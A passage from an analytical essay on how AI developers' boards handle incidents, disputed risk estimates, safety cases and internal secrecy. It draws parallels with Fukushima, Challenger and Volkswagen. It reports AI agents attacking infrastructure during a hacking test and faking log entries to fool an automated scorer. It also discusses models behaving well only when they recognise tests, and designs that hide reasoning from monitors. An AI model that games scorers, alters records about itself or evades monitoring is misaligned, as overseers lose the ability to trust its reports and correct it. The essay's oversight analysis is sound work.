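The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. Employees who are overruled when they want to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders, the same group that reportedly told two worried employees in the spring that testing had to move as fast as possible. NASA, by contrast, has no flights to keep on schedule. Still, OpenAI calls its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and regular publication should also help the directors, because they can read about an incident in Fortune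 without anyone inside the company filtering the information first.

### Stopping work after a near miss

OpenAI has also paused its most advanced training twice. The August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and the worrying Astra tests. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work during the pause. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

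According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That was about two months after the Hugging Face attack and four days after OpenAI published its disclosure framework.

March and his colleagues would have recognised the ambiguity. A critic could say that containment failed again despite the repairs, while a defender could say that OpenAI now stops work over a limited breach, whereas in June its staff let a test continue after an alert. Both are right, and the record suggests that OpenAI improved its response to trouble faster than its ability to prevent it. Pausing twice when no injury had been reported is a strong response compared with that of BP, which kept Texas City running after three deaths in 2004.

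Such pauses are expensive for a company whose rivals carry on. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a temporary halt to developing new frontier models. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, while other executives warned that a slowdown could entrench the leading laboratories.

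### Six days of independent investigation

AI has no equivalent of the Chemical Safety Board, which spent two years investigating the Texas City explosion. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, one more than originally planned. The extra visit mattered because, on the first two, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and the investigators revised their report substantially.

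They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, why, and whether they concealed it. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Several others from METR's list were out of scope, including whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work was also out of scope. A director deciding whether to let the next training run go ahead would want answers to these excluded questions.

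The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

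OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings and thought OpenAI's staff forthcoming, but they admit that some of their drafting decisions took account of the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in, a risk that government air-crash investigators do not face.

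Even basic facts about the incident remain in dispute. Wheatley writes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI says that one of its own alerts led it to discover the attack, and that it then notified Hugging Face. The dates support OpenAI's account, since the attack was discovered only about a week after it happened. But no independent body has checked, because OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's remit.

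METR's proposal for future cases would go much further. Independent researchers could run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they could also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, by which time a developer could be close to releasing its next model.

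### What a near miss can teach about the next model

A near miss can reveal a cause of failure that remains after the model involved is replaced. The hacking test in the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on apparently impossible problems kept trying increasingly extreme methods, so OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or report that a task is broken. OpenAI learned this without anyone dying, and the lesson could apply to any model trained to keep trying.

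Near misses are much less useful for estimating how often things will go wrong. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. If the rate can change that much for a single model, that model's record is weak evidence of how often a successor will go wrong.

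The number of near misses could fall even as the danger rises. Suppose one model breaks out of its test environment ten times a year, and one breakout in 1,000 causes serious harm. Its more capable successor breaks out only five times a year, but one breakout in 50 causes serious harm. The board would see breakouts fall by half, although the expected harm had grown tenfold. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. NASA warns that the voluntary reports it collects cannot show how common a hazard is, so safety staff use them mainly to find causes.

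Directors might do better to track how the company finds its incidents. They could ask how many days passed before somebody noticed each one, and whether that person worked for the company. These figures describe the organisation more than the model, so they should still be useful after the next model is released. They would have looked bad for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because outsiders were the first to report both the wiki posts and the Hugging Face break-in.

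Incidents are harder to find when they leave no visible damage. The Texas City refinery explosion was obvious to everyone nearby, but an invented earnings figure looks like any other number, and a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Older industries have had hidden hazards too. Asbestos harmed workers for decades before most of them fell ill, and companies were slow to act on the evidence.

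AI developers also replace their products much faster than aircraft makers do, but this is a difference of degree, because both industries have to judge a new product partly by the record of an old one. The long record of earlier 737s gave little warning of the flight-control system that contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. If so, directors don't need to wait for an AI disaster before demanding those controls.

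AI developers come closest to differing in kind from high-hazard industries where an AI system can alter the evidence about itself. At Texas City, BP's managers could misread the count of leaks and its staff could fail to report one, but the equipment itself had no means of changing the record. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined, agents had faked some entries to show a different command from the one they had run. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the fakes were small and easy to spot, but the same technique would work on a log that people read.

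## How boards handle risk evidence that experts dispute

Refinery staff agree that petrol vapour explodes, but someone at an AI developer who finds a worrying test result often has to persuade colleagues that it matters. Some specialists believe advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people, others consider that very unlikely, and those who worry disagree about how it would happen. On the mismatch view, this disagreement leaves an AI developer's directors worse off than BP's, who could have learned the truth by asking an engineer. Directors who ask two AI researchers may get incompatible answers and be unable to tell whether a warning is more than an opinion.

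Specialists in the older high-hazard industries also disagreed about the danger before the Fukushima nuclear accident and the loss of *Challenger*, and managers had to decide anyway.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the offshore Japan Trench and cause a large tsunami. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any one stretch. Some seismologists doubted the forecast because nobody knew of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the research body itself rated its confidence as fairly low.

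In March 2008 engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary used the forecast to model a tsunami at the plant and calculated that the water would reach 15.7 metres. The reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and TEPCO had planned for 5.7 metres. That summer staff took the estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, and told him that a sea wall would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast first.

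TEPCO's chairman and president, who ranked above Muto, heard less than he did. At a meeting in February 2009, a manager mentioned to them that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, later testified that the manager had sounded sceptical and that he himself had left the matter to the nuclear division. TEPCO gave the national regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

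Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the estimate should have counted as a warning. In a shareholder lawsuit in 2022, the Tokyo District Court ruled that the forecast was reliable enough that executives should have acted on it. It ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned this in June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, because the forecast was not solid enough to oblige them to shut the plant while TEPCO built defences. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two former executives on criminal charges. The shareholders said they would appeal against the High Court's ruling.

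The High Court was deciding what the law could require of an executive, which is less than a careful board might do. Still, these judges could not agree on how seriously TEPCO should have taken the forecast, even though they had years of hearings and knew that the tsunami had struck, while Katsumata had only a sentence or two from a manager.

TEPCO also had options between shutting the plant and waiting for a study. The District Court thought that watertight doors and rooms might have prevented the worst of the accident. Further down the coast, Japan Atomic Power Company had raised the wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai plant from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture increased its tsunami estimate. In 2011 the water there reached about 5.4 metres, and the plant kept enough emergency power to cool its reactor. A wall might not have saved Fukushima, however. Most of the Supreme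 Court judges hearing a separate case in 2022 thought that defences based on the 2008 estimate would probably have failed, because the earthquake was far larger than forecast and the water came from another direction.

### The night before *Challenger*

NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on the cold morning of 28 January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the rockets, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to stop hot gas escaping.

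The engineers' evidence was ambiguous. The 53°F launch had shown the worst leakage past the seals, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. NASA managers objected to the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' protests. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, although contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe.

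The Rogers Commission found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know that the contractor, Thiokol, had originally recommended against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it. They heard only that Thiokol supported the launch.

A few hours' work might have settled much of the argument. The engineers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged seals. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300 (35 in 10,626). This comparison looks obvious partly because of hindsight, but the data were already in the files. A director who knew nothing about rubber could have asked how warm it had been for the flights without damage.

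Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them.

Experts dispute the risks in both AI and the high-hazard industries, but in AI they disagree about more than likelihood. Everyone at TEPCO understood that deep water would disable the plant's electrical equipment, as everyone at Thiokol understood what hot gas could do to a rocket. They disagreed mostly about how likely these failures were. AI researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold, which makes it harder to know what evidence would settle the question.

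### When experts give a board different odds

Suppose an AI developer's board has to decide whether to delay a release. The delay would prevent a possible disaster that would cost 50 times as much as the delay. Delaying then has the lower expected cost if the probability of disaster is above 1 in 50, or 2 per cent.

Two experts may agree that an accident would cause a loss of 50 units but disagree about how likely it is. One puts the risk at 1 per cent, expects a loss of 0.5 and would release the model, while the other puts it at 20 per cent, expects a loss of 10 and would delay. If the directors read only "we estimate the risk at 1 per cent", they see an accurate report of one expert's estimate but not the disagreement that could change their decision.

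The directors can decide without working out which expert is right. If they give weight w to the worried expert's estimate of 20 per cent and the rest to the calmer expert's estimate of 1 per cent, their own estimate is 0.01 + 0.19w. This exceeds the 2 per cent limit when w is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent, so they should release the model only if they are at least about 95 per cent confident in the calmer expert.

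A similar calculation suggests that TEPCO's wall was a better investment than its executives thought. If the wall had cost ¥50 billion, the damages that the District Court awarded would have been 266 times that amount, so a wall that worked would have paid for itself if the chance of such a disaster during its life was above about 0.4 per cent. The government's forecast was 6 per cent in 30 years. An executive who thought that forecast had only a 1 in 15 chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no danger, should still have built the wall.

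If a disaster would be 1,000 times as harmful as a delay, the threshold for delaying a release falls to a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. Anyone with a little credibility could then block every release by giving a higher estimate, so a board needs the reasons behind each estimate as well as the number.

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. The value of a delay therefore depends on what the company does with it. A delay only postpones the disaster if the company changes nothing, but if the company uses it to remove half the risk, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

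Sometimes a cheaper precaution makes the disagreement irrelevant. One that worked as well as the delay at a tenth of the cost would be worth its cost if the risk were above 0.2 per cent, so both experts would support it. Tokai's higher wall was a precaution of this kind. When experts disagree, directors could reasonably ask which precautions all of them would support.

### What AI experts disagree about

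Much of the evidence about a model's behaviour comes from tests, and Schuett has raised the possibility that a model comes to behave well only when it detects one. A good score could therefore mean that the model behaves well outside tests too, or only that it recognises them.

A model might misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspected this in 95 per cent of tests, evaluators would see it misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of them. A director who saw only that figure would have no reason to ask how the model behaved outside tests.

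Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly during them, while some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring cars in ordinary driving. Some of Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software because they had installed it, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The remedy may still carry over, and an AI developer's board could ask for evidence of how models behave in real use as well as in tests.

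Experts may also disagree about what a company's own measurements mean. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which also read a private version of the report, thought this statement understated the acceleration.

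In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version was less reassuring, with Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

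METR was also uncertain how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team thought that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate from benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on one assumption about how difficult the test tasks were. METR adds that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

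Anthropic largely accepted METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own, though it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 9 November Anthropic published a document in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, had not met the threshold. The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing based this on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, and thinks both statements can be true.

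This disagreement is narrower than the public argument about whether AI will destroy humanity. Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same evidence, agreed that the immediate risk was low, and estimated figures close to 2. The difficulty came from reporting an uncertain figure as above or below a threshold. "Not yet" sounds much calmer than "roughly", even though an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is hardly different from 2.03.

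Anthropic's directors may have read the private version, and if so, they had a fairer account than the public did. Outsiders can't check this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with publishing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, but his approval presumes that it did not silently omit the worst. METR was more critical. It had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before AI could fully automate it. Later in the year, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication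 but allowed it without redactions.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's employees also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have differed in public too. Axios reported that in August, Anthropic saw no need to slow down, while Sam Altman described OpenAI's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment".

A board could commission a survey to find out how widely its staff share a worry, like the one consultants did at Texas City. It would have to choose the questions carefully. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast. People may be more reliable on whether they have seen a model get round a restriction than on how dangerous AI is in general.

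Experts who disagree about the future can still agree on a particular decision. When OpenAI withheld a new model in September because it fell short in safety tests, academics commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford saw momentum for a slowdown across the industry. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought slowing down was not the point and governments should regulate. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's wanted companies to slow deployment but continue research. All three approved of withholding the model. A board that waited for experts to agree about AI in general would have missed their agreement on this decision.

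### Safety cases

High-hazard industries use safety cases to put scattered and disputed evidence into a form that a decision-maker can examine. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then find the step that seems weak. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

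OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November it set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

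In aviation, engineers list the hazards, write requirements that would prevent them, and verify that the finished system meets those requirements. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, write that they know of no modern airliner that crashed because the verification failed. The accidents came from requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, as with the 737 MAX, where Boeing did not properly deal with the failure of a single sensor.

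Nobody understands a trained AI model well enough to show that it will always meet a requirement. The company that trains a general-purpose model also can't list all its hazards, because the company doesn't know everything that customers will connect the model to.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineering can avoid unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. Engineers usually first draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then argue that the system is safe in its intended use under stated conditions. The incidents at OpenAI show how that boundary could be too narrow, since an engineer drawing one around a hacking test in April 2026 would probably not have included a German wiki.

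Bloomfield and Rushby offer a partial solution. Operators of a nuclear reactor measure a few things, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything that happens in the core. A separate protection system steps in if any of these leaves its safe range. A developer could similarly put independently tested guards around a model it does not fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this approach in the company frameworks they examined, which relied on adversarial testing and on adjusting the model itself. OpenAI's newer monitors are closer to what they recommend, although engineers know much more about which temperatures are dangerous than about which agent behaviours are.

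A clean record can't fill these gaps either. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk of disaster per release is no higher than the 2 per cent threshold, directors would need 149 releases in a row without one. A safety case for AI therefore depends almost entirely on its argument and on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

Safety cases can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the British government, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. They left open more than 40 per cent of the hazards they identified. A director without a degree in machine learning can still ask how many hazards in a safety case remain open, and whether anybody tried to prove the argument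 wrong.

### Reporting dissent and shifting the burden of proof

Reporting dissent probably transfers more easily than safety cases do, because it doesn't require anyone to settle the science first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review. Under NASA's rules, both sides of an unresolved technical disagreement should write it up together, with the facts they agree on, the reasons for each position and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. Under such a rule, the officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch should have received the engineers' objection along with Thiokol's approval.

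An AI developer could attach a page of this kind to each board paper on a major release or training run. The page would give the highest and lowest serious risk estimates from people who had examined the evidence, their reasons, and the finding that would change each person's mind. Katsumata would have learned much more from such a page than from a sceptical remark in a meeting. But staff might exaggerate to get attention, and directors who receive a dissent with every release could come to treat it as routine.

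The range of expert estimates might also miss the true value, because experts sometimes err in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If even people who study the danger closely can estimate too low, a page that records their disagreement could make directors too confident that the true value lies within the range.

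The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, because neither side can prove its case and the default decides the outcome. TEPCO's default was to keep the plant running until somebody showed that the forecast was right. Muto's request for a study was reasonable, but nothing protected the plant while the engineers deliberated. A board could have asked for the study and set a date to start building defences unless the forecast had been refuted by then.

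Proposals for AI increasingly place the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In December 2026 OpenAI went further, proposing that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that common rules would help because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

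Baronchelli compares releasing a model that has failed its safety tests to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair for a model that has already failed. But regulators and carmakers agree on how quickly a car should stop, and no such standard exists for how reliably an AI agent should stay within its instructions. If the executives who want to release a model also decide what counts as proof, they can meet almost any burden of proof.

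In 1986, NASA rightly required contractors to show that it was safe to launch. But during one evening's conference call before the Challenger launch, with the countdown under way, the burden shifted to the engineers to show that it was unsafe. Directors of an AI developer would do better to write down, before test results arrive, what evidence they require, and to insist that anyone who wants to relax the requirement ask them first.

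## Secrecy for security and what it hides from directors

A board that has written down what evidence it requires still has to see that evidence. AI developers have good reasons to show their most sensitive work to very few people. Compartmentalization, which limits each person's access to the information their own work requires, protects secrets from thieves, but it can hide a danger from the people who would recognise it or from the directors who could stop it.

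### Why developers restrict access

A company can't undo a leak of its model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to copy. Training methods can be even easier to steal, because a researcher may be able to explain the essential idea from memory.

Insiders have already stolen secrets from AI companies. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. In October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years,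 sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, reports that a court filing alleges he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Tighter limits on what employees can read might have hindered that search, but they would not have kept a recorder out of the room.

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The company kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see details of projects unrelated to their job. The size of the collection used to give some protection, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared code doesn't include model weights.

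OpenAI's directors have themselves supported tighter limits on internal access to information. In 2024 the Safety and Security Committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and made recommendations to the full board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which announced the results, lists "expanded internal information segmentation" among the security measures the company was pursuing. By then OpenAI was already restricting access to some projects by putting them in "tents", the Financial Times reported in July 2025. While the company was developing its o1 model, for example, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been admitted to the project.

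Other developers emphasise protecting the weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise certain kinds of access and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends stronger security as models become more capable. Both companies drew on a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which advised developers to give fewer people access to weights.

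Simple arithmetic supports the advice to limit how many people know a secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5 per cent. In practice, some people are more likely to leak than others, and a foreign intelligence service will look for the weakest of them, which is another reason to keep the number small.

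### Between teams, up to the board and out to evaluators

Information about a danger can move between teams, up to the board, or out to independent evaluators. A reason for restricting one of these flows may not justify restricting another, because they differ greatly in how many people they involve and which secrets those people need.

Restricting the flow of information between teams improves security the most, since it can remove hundreds of people from the access list. It also reduces the chance that somebody notices a problem more than any other restriction. If one employee in 100 would recognise a particular danger on seeing the evidence, at least one of 1,000 readers will almost certainly do so, but the chance falls to about 40 per cent with 50 readers. The company can improve those odds by choosing the 50 carefully, provided that it knows in advance which specialists it will need.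 Before July 2026 several groups at OpenAI each held part of the evidence about its agents, although nothing published so far attributes that to access rules.

Sending information to the board adds very little to the risk of a leak. If six directors join the 50 people who know a secret, the chance of a leak in a year rises from about 4.9 to 5.4 per cent. Directors also seldom need the secrets that thieves most want. They have no use for the model's weights, and they can usually judge a test result or a near miss without knowing how to reproduce the model.

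OpenAI's o1 shows that a company can close off a project from most of its staff and still inform directors. The Financial Times later described o1 as one of the projects that were "tented", or closed off in this way, but OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations. The review does not show whether directors heard of any problems during training, before there were results to review.

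Sometimes, however, the detail a company wants to keep secret is also the source of the danger. In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. A safety researcher can hardly explain why that is worrying without revealing something about the design that rivals would like to know. This makes it difficult to share information with outsiders, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from directors, who are responsible for the design whether or not they know about it.

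OpenAI now has an arrangement that gives its board more of outside assessors' findings than the public can see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would send assessors to work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

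The public therefore learns nothing from this pilot about OpenAI's unreleased models, though a committee of directors may learn a good deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a different restriction in Apollo's arrangement, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

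Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but does not think they meet that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also consider the programme much weaker than OpenAI promised.

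Transluce reports directly to the committee, so OpenAI's managers can't soften its findings, but they can decide which evaluations and records it sees. Managers also select the information that reaches directors through ordinary reporting, so the assessment adds less than a fully independent one would. Transluce's best protection is its promise to report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined to provide, since directors can then ask about the refusals.

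Whoever controls access to a secret project can have the same influence over directors without withholding any document from them. OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. If executives decide who may join a secret project, they also decide which members of those teams will know enough to warn a director about it. Everyone who meets the directors could then answer their questions honestly without the directors learning of a problem with the project.

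Company law helps directors only partly. In Delaware, directors may inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as a director, and an internal security policy doesn't override that right. But directors can't ask for the records of a project they don't know exists.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

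OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). A week later it added that the policies were clear and its investigation thorough (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

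The Wall Street Journal later gave a more specific version, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing details of its model designs, partly through disappearing messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The inquiry began after the press report about Astra's design.

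In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of that report. They argue that the report damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that humans can't monitor. They also believe their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs, and say the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

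The three gave different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for the access to be removed, but IT staff failed to do so, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs because they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

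Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because they don't know what information changed hands, if any did, or which rules were in force at the time. News reports also differ on what the information was about. The Wall Street Journal described model designs, while Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The directors are in a better position, because the committee could compare the messages with the written policies and see whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says. It is not known whether the committee has done so.

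In the letter, Balesni describes working on the proposed limits with board members and senior executives, so at least one specialist had some direct contact with directors. The letter also mentions rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them. If someone did leak a board paper, executives would have an understandable reason to put less in future papers, and directors would lose information because of someone else's breach. But nobody has publicly established what the memo was or whether anyone shared it improperly.

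The researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because employees who don't know which rule they broke can't be sure of following it themselves. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company's security, because employees would find them easier to follow.

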